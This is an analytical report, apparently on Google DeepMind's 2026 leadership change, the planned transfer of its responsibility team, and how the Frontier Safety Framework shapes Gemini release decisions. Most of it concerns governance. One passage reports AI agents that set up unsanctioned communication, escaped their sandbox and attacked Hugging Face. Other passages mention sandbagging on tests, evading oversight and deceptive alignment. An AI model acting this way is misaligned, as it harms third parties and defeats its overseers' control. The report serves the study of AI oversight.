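Pichai and Hassabis did not say who can stop the release of a model. As chief executive, Hassabis could presumably have held one back unless Pichai overruled him, and Kavukcuoglu presumably can now. The announcement leaves open whether Hassabis, as chair, sees test results before a launch, keeps a place on any of the laboratory's safety councils, or must be given an answer if he objects. For catastrophic risk, these details matter more than the titles. If Hassabis has a formal right to object, the laboratory may have lost little by the change. But if he learns of a bad result only when Kavukcuoglu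 chooses to tell him, his influence depends on the two staying on good terms.

Three engineers at the laboratory told Nolan that Hassabis's loss of the chief executive title meant Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" and said many colleagues were upset, both about Hassabis and about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. A Google spokesperson said Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The title probably protected the laboratory's independence less than the engineers' reaction suggests, because Hassabis reported to Pichai while he held it, and Pichai had already refused to let DeepMind become semi-independent.

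### The reasons given

Hassabis explained the change by writing that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could put his "full attention" on shaping the future of AGI. But Hassabis also wrote that he would be doing more at Isomorphic Labs to speed up its search for new medicines, so he will have to divide his attention between AGI and running a drug company.

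Pichai also had a more immediate aim. He wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and that the laboratory had to keep moving fast. Neither message contains the word "safety", whereas the same two men had promised safer systems as well as faster progress when they announced the merger in 2023. The difference deserves little weight, because a note about who is getting which job need not cover everything the company cares about. Hassabis also wrote that it was critical to "get the next steps right" for humanity, although the only instruction about pace that staff received that day was to speed up.

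Alphabet did not tell Cai what had prompted the changes or why they all came at once. Albergotti's sources said that Hassabis had not been forced out. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* contrasted this account with a less friendly one from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that people close to the laboratory suspected Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis in a falling-out at the top. The Next Web called this informed speculation, and Google had not responded to it.

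Some of Hassabis's former colleagues had described a longer-running disagreement over money, telling Reuters in 2025 that he often put science ahead of revenue and had opposed projects that might have earned more for Alphabet. Three said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective. His allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business. But senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells AI to other companies, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's promotion, according to one person with direct knowledge. Kavukcuoglu had worked more closely with them than Hassabis had, and the same person expected him to steer Gemini further towards products.

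These accounts suggest that commercial pressure helped decide who runs the laboratory. None of them describes a dispute over safety. A manager who cares more about products may have less patience with long safety tests, but he may just as easily recognize that a dangerous release would badly damage the products. The cheers from Google Cloud do not show which will be true of Kavukcuoglu.

### London and Mountain View

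For months before the announcement, staff in London had heard rumours that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Workers told Nolan they felt a "background pressure" in that direction. The appointment of a head who worked in California seemed to confirm the rumours. Some employees wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave the company, and some who were trying to form a union worried that American managers would be harder to negotiate with.

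Google denied that power was shifting. Its spokesperson said the company remained committed to London, and that Hassabis and much of the laboratory's leadership would stay there. Hassabis said in his message that he would work from the laboratory's new London offices, Platform 37.

Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times makes the denial hard to accept where Gemini is concerned. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who headed an important AI coding effort, had both moved from Britain to California, where many of the leaders responsible for Gemini were now based. Other senior people had left the London office, including David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, who went earlier in the year to start his own company. Nolan also named three AlphaFold veterans who had joined Anthropic: John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Google can keep a large office in London, with Hassabis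 in it, and still make its main decisions about Gemini in California.

There was a practical case for bringing the leaders together. After the 2023 merger, the researchers from DeepMind and Google Brain still worked on separate continents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both sides. The same difficulty may affect decisions about when to stop a project, and a single centre could make it clearer who is responsible for a risky release.

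The move may still harm safety, because London researchers who share the founders' worry about AGI may find it harder to influence a manager eight time zones away than one in their own building. But Kavukcuoglu spent most of his career at the London laboratory, and his move alone is not evidence that he stopped sharing its concerns.

### What the two men have said about catastrophic risk

Hassabis has talked about the dangers of AGI for years, and in 2026 he became more insistent. In May he told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a period in which AI advances too fast for people to keep up. In an interview for Axios' *AI+* (2026) soon afterwards, he admitted that he had chosen provocative words to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. His central estimate for AGI's arrival was 2030, though he now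 thought 2029 was possible.

He wanted safety work to speed up. He welcomed the American government's renewed interest, while the White House was considering an order requiring tests of new models before release. He called the controversy over Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, "a good warning shot across the bow". He said AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would be "a little bit like a practice run" for society before much stronger systems arrived.

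His actions have been less consistent than his words. He ran the laboratory while it developed its rules for catastrophic risk, but he also gave up on outside control of DeepMind and put his name to Google's decision to end its weapons pledge. Throughout his time as chief executive of Google DeepMind, he was racing to build the technology he was warning about. It would therefore be too simple to say that his stepping back removed a restraint on the laboratory.

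Hassabis told Axios that he was discussing some ideas about safety with the heads of other leading laboratories, but he would not give details. He has been more specific about the standards body he called for in 2026. His model for it is FINRA, a private organisation that works under a federal agency and can fine stockbrokers or bar them from the industry. If an AI body had similar powers, Google would have to satisfy it whoever was running the laboratory. Hassabis may have more time to argue for one in his new role, and giving up operational control is a smaller loss if he succeeds. Until governments create such a body, though, Google can decline to follow his advice as chair.

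Kavukcuoglu has said much less in public about catastrophic risk than Hassabis. We can infer almost nothing about his views from this, because Hassabis spoke for the laboratory until August while Kavukcuoglu kept a low profile and got the models built. He has since become more visible, mainly by presenting new models. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced what Google called its strongest model, with particular skill in cybersecurity and long tasks. Skill in cybersecurity can help people break into computer systems as well as defend them.

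Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on another model in the same family, came out that month. It has chapters on CBRN risk, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes tests by outside organisations. It also examines whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. The laboratory therefore kept publishing detailed work on catastrophic risk after Kavukcuoglu took over. As the person in charge, he deserves some credit for that, but many teams contributed and the framework behind the work predates his appointment, so the work is weak evidence of his personal views.

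His clearest statement on the subject concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In an interview published on 29 November, he called it a major factor in the lab's recent progress and promised that Google would keep human oversight to reduce the risks, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

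Self-improvement matters for catastrophic risk because a system that speeds up its own development could become dangerous before anyone has time to test it. Hassabis told Axios in May that all the leading laboratories were working on it, and that it brought risks as well as faster research. He called what existed then "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that made engineers much more productive.

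Kavukcuoglu's stronger term is consistent with the Argon report if he was using it loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. In that report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of this research while people remained involved.

According to figures The News International took from the report, changes to the laboratory's code with roughly 75 per cent AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent of the total in April to 91 per cent in September. But around 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. For now, engineers supervise most of this work simply because the AI cannot finish it without them. If the models stop needing that help, Kavukcuoglu will have to spend time and money to keep the oversight he has promised.

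## The move of the responsibility, policy and human-resources teams out of Google DeepMind

In late August 2026, three weeks after Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was about to move several teams out of it. Woo had seen an internal email announcing that the responsibility team, about 90 people, would join global affairs in early September. The laboratory's policy and human-resources teams would also move to the parent company.

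Nearly everything the public knows about the plan comes from Woo's story. The fullest openly available account of it is Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which adds that the newspaper also saw discussions on an internal message board. Google defended the plan in its statement to the Journal and did not deny it, so there is little doubt that it existed. It is harder to judge how strongly the staff felt, because some members of the team were worried but nobody has reported how many.

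The transfer of the policy staff was the least surprising part. Owen Larter, who spoke for the laboratory on the testing of frontier models in July, already had "global affairs" in his job title, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). His work resembled what Walker's division did for the rest of Google. But the policy staff also advised the laboratory's own management. In April, for example, Hassabis referred Turner's framework for military contracts to two of them. After the transfer, an employee with a similar idea would need a fair hearing from the division that manages Google's relations with governments, including those that want the contracts.

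Human resources has much less to do with catastrophic risk. A central office might be slower to hire rare specialists, or less willing to pay them outside Google's usual scales, but no source reports either problem.

### Whether the transfer went ahead

Google does not appear to have publicly confirmed the transfer, and no later press report seems to have done so. The best clue from the following months is a job advertisement. On 20 October, *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the laboratory was recruiting physicists and nuclear engineers for its team on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and high-yield explosives. That team was part of a larger one called Responsible Development and Innovation.

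The work Google had planned to move out of Google DeepMind included testing for nuclear risk. But about seven weeks after the planned date, a job doing that testing was still listed as a Google DeepMind position.

Google may have delayed the transfer or left some of the testers where they were. More probably, it changed whom the team reported to without changing the team's name or recruitment pages, as companies often do when they reorganise. The advertisement is therefore only weak evidence that the plan failed, and stronger evidence that Google still wanted people to test for nuclear risk, since it offered them $174,000 to $252,000 a year and a 15 per cent bonus.

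Google began launching its Gemini 4 models in mid-October. If the transfer happened on time, the testers would have changed divisions just as they were preparing for several releases close together. Google completed the CBRN tests for October's Gemini 4 Argon report, but outsiders cannot tell from the report which division the testers belonged to.

### What the responsibility team does

A responsibility group that tests whether Gemini can help someone build a weapon does technical work, though on an organisation chart it can look like policy and human resources, as a function that supports a laboratory without building its models. The term "non-technical" does fit human resources, whose staff can do their jobs without ever running a model.

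Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Chemist*, for a post in Responsible Development and Innovation, describes this work. Applicants needed a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry and at least two years of postdoctoral or equivalent experience. The chemist would build tests of how far a model could help a person past each of the obstacles that keep most people from making a chemical weapon: getting the ingredients, carrying out the synthesis and turning the product into a working weapon. Some of the tests are red-teaming exercises, in which the tester plays an attacker and tries to get usable instructions out of the model.

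The results also need a chemist's judgement. A model may write a confident-sounding ten-step recipe that would fail at the fourth step, and a software engineer might be unable to tell it from one that works. Google would need to respond quite differently to each. The chemist also explains the results to executives and works with research engineers on safeguards.

Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is also difficult because much of the relevant information is secret, and Google cannot include it in its tests. According to Wilkins, the laboratory preferred applicants who could develop "dual use science proxies for weapons topics", which are unclassified scientific problems that draw on similar knowledge. Radiation hydrodynamics, for instance, is the study of how intense radiation heats and moves matter, and it is useful in both fusion research and thermonuclear weapon design. If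 a model does very well on the unclassified problem, the testers have reason to worry about the secret one. How much reason depends on how similar the two problems are, which only someone who knows weapons physics can estimate.

The responsibility team also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. This work is closer to social science than to engineering, but it still requires access to new models. To find out whether a new version of Gemini makes lonely users more dependent on it, researchers have to observe people using that version.

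The label affects what a manager thinks to ask. A manager merging two human-resources offices mainly wants to know whether they duplicate each other's work, but for a team of testers, the more important question is whether they can still access the models.

### The safety groups that stayed

Google was keeping some of its safety work in the laboratory. Some members of the responsibility team asked to transfer to research teams that were staying. No report has named Shah's AGI safety and alignment team among those leaving.

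Some of the people who defend Gemini against dangerous uses also seem to have stayed. In June 2026 the laboratory was hiring for a Frontier Safety Mitigation team within its Gemini Safety team, according to its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026). The team's engineers build classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse. They look for coordinated attacks spread over many users' conversations and help penalise accounts that keep trying. They also build their own tests and do red-teaming on CBRN risk, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

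The laboratory would therefore still be able to test for catastrophic risk without the responsibility team. But it would rely heavily on people whose main job is to build the safeguards, and they would often be checking their own work. Their skills also differ from the responsibility team's. The June advertisement listed five years of software development and did not mention chemistry or biology degrees. An engineer can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, but needs a specialist to choose the right questions and recognise a dangerous answer.

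Google's plan would split a single task between divisions. If a chemist in global affairs found that Gemini revealed a step in making a nerve agent, the engineers who could fix it would work for Kavukcuoglu. The two groups could still cooperate well, but they would have to agree on priorities without a shared manager below Pichai to settle disagreements.

### The staff's objections and Google's reply

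Members of the responsibility team expected the move to compromise the independence of their research and make it harder for them to detect threats. They also feared that they would no longer see what the Gemini developers were doing and so would be unable to ask the right research questions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. DIGITIMES reported a specific worry about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Google turned down the requests to transfer to the research teams.

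All these objections were predictions, since the staff made them before the move. They came from people who knew the work and were willing to change jobs inside the company to avoid the new arrangement. But some of the unhappiness may have been about status, since employees often dislike being moved to a less prestigious part of a company, and a famous research laboratory is more attractive to a scientist than a lobbying division.

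A manager who cared about testing had good reason to refuse the transfers, because losing the most worried specialists might have left the team unable to do its tests. But Google could also have treated the requests as a warning about the plan and left the CBRN testers in the laboratory, and there is no sign that it considered this. Specialists who cannot transfer can still resign, and Google would then lose their knowledge altogether.

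Google replied that many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This argument has some merit. A chemist designing a test could learn how real users try to get around filters from the Trust and Safety team, which is also in global affairs, and the two teams might stop duplicating each other's tests.

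But Google's reply does not address the main complaint. The staff feared losing contact with the Gemini developers, and Google promised them more contact with other responsibility teams. It could have reassured them fairly easily, for example by saying that they would keep the same access to unreleased models, but the published part of its statement contains no such promise.

### The moves of 2024

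Google had moved its responsibility staff at least twice before, and in April 2024 it moved some of them into Google DeepMind, for the opposite reason.

| Date | Staff | New home | Google's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | About 90 per cent of the Responsible Innovation team | Trust and Safety, in global affairs | To put responsible AI at the centre of its trust and safety work |
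| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams from Google Research | Google DeepMind | "To be closer to where the models are built and scaled" |
| Early September 2026, as planned | About 90 people in the responsibility team | Global affairs | To bring its responsibility teams closer together |

Google's Responsible Innovation team, founded in 2018, the year of the protests over Project Maven, checked whether the company's projects complied with its AI Principles. It reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023, including Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini. Most teams did not have to consult it, according to Digital Watch, although its founder, Jen Gennai, urged them to do so early. Chen (2024) reported in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* that Gennai and a colleague, Sara Tangdall, left the team in January 2024, when Google was splitting it up. About a tenth of the staff stayed behind.

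Employees wondered then, as they did in 2026, whether the work would survive. Google said it would but gave few details about how the reviews would work. The precedent is imperfect because the Responsible Innovation team mostly reviewed other people's plans, so it needed their cooperation more than access to an unfinished model.

The April move is the more useful comparison. In his note to employees, Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams were moving to Google DeepMind and mentioned that other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, where Google was "investing more in AI testing and evals". He expected the two changes to clarify who was responsible for what. Google seemed to be following a sensible rule of putting people who studied the models with those who built them, and people who checked the finished products with other product-safety staff.

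Under that rule, the CBRN testers belong in the laboratory, because a model acquires its knowledge of chemistry during training and every product built on it inherits that knowledge. Where the chatbot researchers belong is less clear, since a chatbot's effect on its users depends a good deal on the product's design. But the team that designs the Gemini app has been in the laboratory since October 2024, so the same reasoning would probably keep these researchers there too.

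Google may have had good reasons to change its mind about the 2024 arrangement after more than two years of experience with it. Perhaps the laboratory's testers and those in Trust and Safety kept interfering with each other's work, but Google has not said so publicly. Some of the 90 people it was now moving away from the models may have joined the laboratory in April 2024 to be closer to them, though no source traces individual careers.

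### Access to models and developers

Testers need to reach a model early, and preferably in more than one form. A finished chatbot usually refuses to discuss nerve agents. From that refusal, a tester can learn that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not how much the model knows or what an attacker could get from it with a cleverer question. To learn that, the tester needs a version without some of the safeguards, which only the developers can supply. King, the laboratory's vice president for responsibility, told Axios in July that Google ran its tests throughout a model's development. If developers get a result halfway through, they can still change how they train the model. If they get it the week before a launch, they can only add a filter or delay the launch.

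Testers also have to know what the developers are planning, because a new way of using a model can create a danger that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI described an example in a technical report the same week that news of Google's plan came out. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, 1,200 AI agents that could not complete a task built themselves a message board, although OpenAI had not enabled them to communicate. Some found a way out of their sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and told the others how. About 700 of the agents then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

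A specialist asking one copy of that model dangerous questions would have had little chance of predicting this. Knowing that colleagues were about to run hundreds of the agents at once would have helped much more. People tend to learn of such plans in meetings and conversations with engineers, long before anyone writes them down, so the staff's worry about asking the right research questions deserves to be taken seriously.

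The responsibility team could still test models from outside Google DeepMind. Google gives outside companies access to its models, and Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that tested Gemini 3. A team inside Google should be able to get at least as much access. But outside testers see only what the laboratory decides to show them. They can still be useful because people inside the laboratory have a fuller view, and the responsibility team's 90 members were a large part of that group.

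The old position inside Google DeepMind was clearly better for access. Google could restore much of that access with written rules, such as a right to test every major version of a model by a fixed date and to attend the meetings where developers plan new capabilities. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has adopted any such rules.

### Pressure from the people who ship

The testers at the laboratory worked for the people whose launches they could delay. This conflict grew sharper in the last weeks before the planned transfer. On the day he took over, Kavukcuoglu said that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but that his main concern was the clearest possible path to delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap". He added that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*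 (2026). He would presumably have had the final say within the laboratory over the testers' budget.

A manager in this position can weaken testing without asking anyone to change a result, for example by giving the testers ten days when they wanted twenty or by turning down their request for another biologist. The testers may also censor themselves. Google offered the chemist's job as a 12-month contract, and someone hoping for a second year may hesitate to delay Gemini over an ambiguous finding.

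The transfer would remove much of this pressure. Walker does not have to deliver the next Gemini model, and his standing does not depend on whether it arrives in October. For a similar reason, banks separate the officers who approve risks from the traders who take them. The plan was an improvement in this respect, and the critics have given Google too little credit for it.

Even so, the testers themselves expected to become less independent. They may have meant a different kind of independence, the freedom to choose their own research questions and pursue them wherever the findings led. Research laboratories commonly give scientists that freedom. Global affairs exists to serve the company's interests with governments, and its managers may expect research to serve that purpose.

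### Pressure from the people who lobby

The new arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the people who find problems with Google's models would share a boss with the people who argue Google's case to legislators. This would probably affect the team's two kinds of work differently.

Suppose the researchers who study chatbots found that heavy use of Gemini made some teenagers more isolated, while Google's lobbyists were opposing a law on chatbots for children. Publishing the study would make the lobbyists' job harder. The manager of both groups could ask for another round of checks, which might last until after the vote, without having to suppress the study. The laboratory's managers would also have disliked the study, since the Gemini app was their product, but they did not have to face the legislators.

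Google's lobbying on CBRN risk was largely consistent with its testing in 2026. Axios reported in July that Larter hoped the Trump administration would produce a "durable framework" for testing frontier models before release, and said the leading laboratories agreed on the need for rigorous tests. A company that tells governments this has an interest in being seen to test well. Its lobbyists also need to know whether its models are safe, since an executive who assures a minister that a model is safe will be badly embarrassed if it is not.

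However, a division that wants to be seen to test well can come to want reassuring results. The testers' findings are often matters of degree. Whether a model gives a novice "some" or "significant" help with a pathogen may depend on how a handful of experiments are interpreted, and a division that has been telling governments that Google has the risk under control would prefer the answer to be "some". This would be a new influence on the testers, and it would be hard to detect from outside.

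I expect pressure over launches to be more dangerous for catastrophic risk than pressure from lobbyists, because it comes with every release and can cut testing short. Lobbyists have more reason to care about what Google publishes afterwards. If so, the move puts the work on weapons under milder pressure, but the research on chatbots and their users under worse pressure.

### A route to someone who can stop a release

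Even with good access and no pressure on the tester, testing is of little use if the results go to people who cannot act on them. Inside Google DeepMind, results had a short route to people who could. Google wrote in its advertisement for the chemist's job that the successful applicant would brief executives and directly influence "Go/No-Go" decisions on releasing models. King also co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

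In July, King told Axios that if a model was reaching a critical capability level without suitable safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had yet reached that threshold in biology, so the situation she described had not arisen. Nobody outside Google has seen whether the old route would have worked when a valuable launch was at stake.

Under the new arrangement, the testers could report serious findings to Pichai through Walker, their own senior executive, without going through Kavukcuoglu. This is an advantage in the worst case, in which the head of the laboratory wants to release a model that the testers consider dangerous, because Kavukcuoglu could not stop Walker from taking the matter to Pichai.

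Most disagreements are much smaller, and the new route is probably worse for these. Suppose the testers want four more days to repeat an experiment that gave a puzzling result. In the laboratory, King could have raised it with a colleague who also worked for Kavukcuoglu, and Kavukcuoglu could have settled it quickly. Once the testers are in another division, the developers can refuse, and only Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, can overrule them. Hardly anyone will go to him over four days. The testers would give way on many small points, and some of the puzzling results they didn't recheck would be early signs of a large problem.

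The Responsibility and Safety Council could make up for this if King kept her seat on it and the laboratory's executives still had to answer her there. Google has not said whether she kept her seat or whether she moved with her team.

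## How tests for catastrophic risk affect the release of a Gemini model

Google's written rules for holding back a dangerous model, the Frontier Safety Framework, did not change when Hassabis handed over the laboratory. The newest version that Google DeepMind lists is dated 17 April 2026, so the same rules applied in October, under the new leader, as in July. But the rules leave a great deal to the judgment of the people who apply them, so a new leader can affect whether a model is held back without changing the rules.

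### From a test to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers four areas of risk. Three are the misuse of a model for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a scale that does severe harm. The fourth combines machine-learning research with misalignment. It covers the risk that a model could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to manage it, or could act against the intentions of the people in charge of the model.

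In each area, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and defines the critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. For CBRN risk, a model reaches this level if it helps people with low or medium resources so much, compared with a world without generative AI, that the expected harm rises to a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model could reach the level by making a very deadly attack only slightly more likely.

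There are two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

Since April 2026 Google has also used a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One level covers CBRN weapons. Another, called stealth and situational awareness, applies when a model understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control.

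Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It mainly uses early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities. Testers are supposed to give the model suitable software and extra computing power, because a determined attacker would do the same. For the levels that concern AI research, Google can also use records of its own progress. It reasons that no outsider is likely to work harder than Google at using Gemini to speed up AI research.

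A later version of a model needs a full assessment only if it has improved in a way that could undermine the earlier conclusion about the model's risks. Google can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its reviewers accept the risk.

Models can improve a good deal between assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google estimates how close it is and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. Google might verify users' identities, train the model to refuse certain requests, or guard the model's weights more closely. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

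However, if Google thinks that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, its response plan may be to move the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because a test that every new model passes easily no longer gives much warning. But moving the threshold would also be convenient for a company in a hurry, and an outsider could not tell from the framework which reason applied.

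Reaching a critical level does not in itself prevent a release either, but Google must first write a safety case, an argument that others can examine for why its safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. Google releases the model only after what it calls "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument. For misuse risks, only releases outside Google need this approval, so employees could keep using a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens. A model that escapes its developers' control can do damage even if it is never released. Google's rules for research and misalignment risks are stricter, and require approval for high-risk internal uses as well.

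### Who reviews the case

In the current text, Google identifies the people who decide only as an "appropriate governance function." Version 2.0, published in February 2025, gave three examples of bodies that would review and approve a response plan: the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust and Safety compliance council in the wider company.

Version 3.1 has a new section on governance, but it is a single paragraph. In it, Google says it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has procedures for escalating concerns. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, criticised the section for leaving out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that the framework now refers to "Google"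 where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind".

The name could have been changed as a legal correction, since Google is the company that has to comply with the law, or because Google plans to spread the work across more of the company. Google made the change in April, so the reorganisation did not cause it. The old councils may well still do the reviews. But because the current text names no council or team, Google could move its CBRN testers to global affairs without breaking any published rule.

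### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Version | Date | Main content or changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | An approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A critical level for harmful manipulation, sharper definitions and more detail on assessing risk |
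| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals |

This description of the framework's two oldest versions relies partly on summaries in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies: *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

Google has widened the framework with almost every version, while competition was getting fiercer. For example, misalignment was still an "exploratory" subject in September 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but since April 2026 it has had a tracked level and a process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

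The GovAI analysis called version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall. It mainly praised the tracked levels, which make Google act before a risk becomes severe, and the security measures, which include background checks and teams that look for insider threats. But it called the new thresholds vague. The tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain how to distinguish them. It is also unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level, which the analysis called arguably the most important new level.

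Version 3.1 was also the only one Google published without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced version 3.0 in a blog post, and the lab added a passage about the tracked levels to that post in April.

### Room for judgement, and for rivals

Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of AI risk is young. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Some judgement is unavoidable, because no one can calculate the probability that a particular chatbot will lead to an attack, and a rule based on a single test score would be easy to apply but often wrong. However, the framework does not set a minimum time for testing.

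When Google weighs the remaining risk of misuse, it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If a competitor's model helps just as much with a cyberattack and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights than it recommends if other companies protect comparable models no better.

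The clause makes sense for any one release, because an attacker who already has a competitor's model gains little from Gemini, and Google would lose customers by withholding it without making anyone safer. It works badly as a rule for the industry, because if every laboratory reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard, and the others can truthfully say that their own releases made hardly any difference. The clause also depends on Google's opinion of how dangerous a competitor's model is. Google has fewer ways to test that model than its own, and some commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

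Google does not apply this argument to models that could automate AI research. Its considerations for releasing such a model leave out what competitors have released. That is reasonable, because losing control of Gemini would be no less dangerous if a competitor had recklessly released a similar model.

The clause about rivals is the framework's clearest sign that competition can affect how much catastrophic risk Google accepts. It was already there in April 2026, when Hassabis was chief executive. Kavukcuoglu inherited it and now has more say than anyone except Pichai over how often the laboratory relies on it.

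### An illustrative case: a biology test close to its threshold

The following case and its numbers are invented. Google is preparing a new Gemini model, and Google's biologists give it 100 problems, each based on an obstacle that keeps untrained people from producing a dangerous pathogen. The model solves 62, which is above the alert threshold of 60 that Google has set. Google's specialists believe that a model scoring about 70 would probably have reached the critical level.

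On 100 problems, chance alone gives this score of 62 per cent a margin of error of almost ten points in each direction. The model's true success rate could be 53 per cent, well below the alert threshold of 60, or 71 per cent, above the critical level of 70. With 400 problems, the margin would shrink to about five points. The same score would then make it unlikely that the model had reached the critical level, but it would still be unclear whether the model was above the alert threshold. Someone has to decide whether writing another 300 problems is worth the specialists' time and a possible delay.

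Even if the score of 62 were exact, two honest experts could disagree about whether to hold the release, because the critical level concerns real-world harm and a written test measures that only indirectly. The research group Epoch AI examined the biology tests that AI companies use and concluded that they do not provide strong evidence that language models can help amateurs develop bioweapons, partly because the tests arguably miss physical work such as handling material in a laboratory. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic had been largely justified in switching on stricter safeguards for one of its models, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible.

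The table follows the result through Google. The third column assumes that the responsibility team moved to global affairs as planned.

| Step | Before August 2026 | After the planned move | What Google has not made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists run the test and interpret the score | Responsibility team, under Hassabis | Responsibility team, under Walker | How it chooses its alert thresholds |
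| Testers ask for more time or another version of the model | Hassabis could settle a dispute | Only Pichai is above both sides | Whether testers have a right to either |
| Google draws up a response plan | Laboratory staff, under Hassabis | Probably laboratory staff, under Kavukcuoglu | The plan, and who approves it |
| Engineers add safeguards and test them | Laboratory, under Hassabis | Laboratory, under Kavukcuoglu | How much the testers can check |
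| Reviewers accept or reject the remaining risk | Probably the Responsibility and Safety Council | Unknown | The current members and their powers |
| Someone approves the release | Presumably Hassabis, unless Pichai overruled him | Presumably Kavukcuoglu, unless Pichai overrules him | Whether anyone else has a veto |

Between 5 August and the planned move in early September, the testers would have answered to Kavukcuoglu, as the engineers did.

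In both columns, the 62 is above the alert threshold, so the rules require Google to estimate how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. The reorganisation affects the parts of the process that depend on people, such as whether the biologist can get an engineer in another division to act on her finding.

If the reviewers do not think the model has reached the critical level, it can be released with any extra safeguards in the response plan. An alert is a reason for more work, but a company can respond to it properly without delaying the release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated 1 August 2025, describes a similar case. It reported that Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer before it answers, had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Google released it with added precautions.

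If the reviewers decide that the model has reached the critical level, Google needs a safety case. The lack of names in the framework matters most at that point. A reviewer who reports to neither Kavukcuoglu nor Walker would be useful, but the published rules don't require one.

### The record of releases

Google's clearest failure to publish a safety report on time came in the spring of 2025, when Hassabis was running the laboratory. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, while promoting it as its most capable model. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

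The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, called it meagre. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a more complete report "once per model family". Bankston feared that Google would then never publish separate results for versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, although these can behave very differently from the original model.

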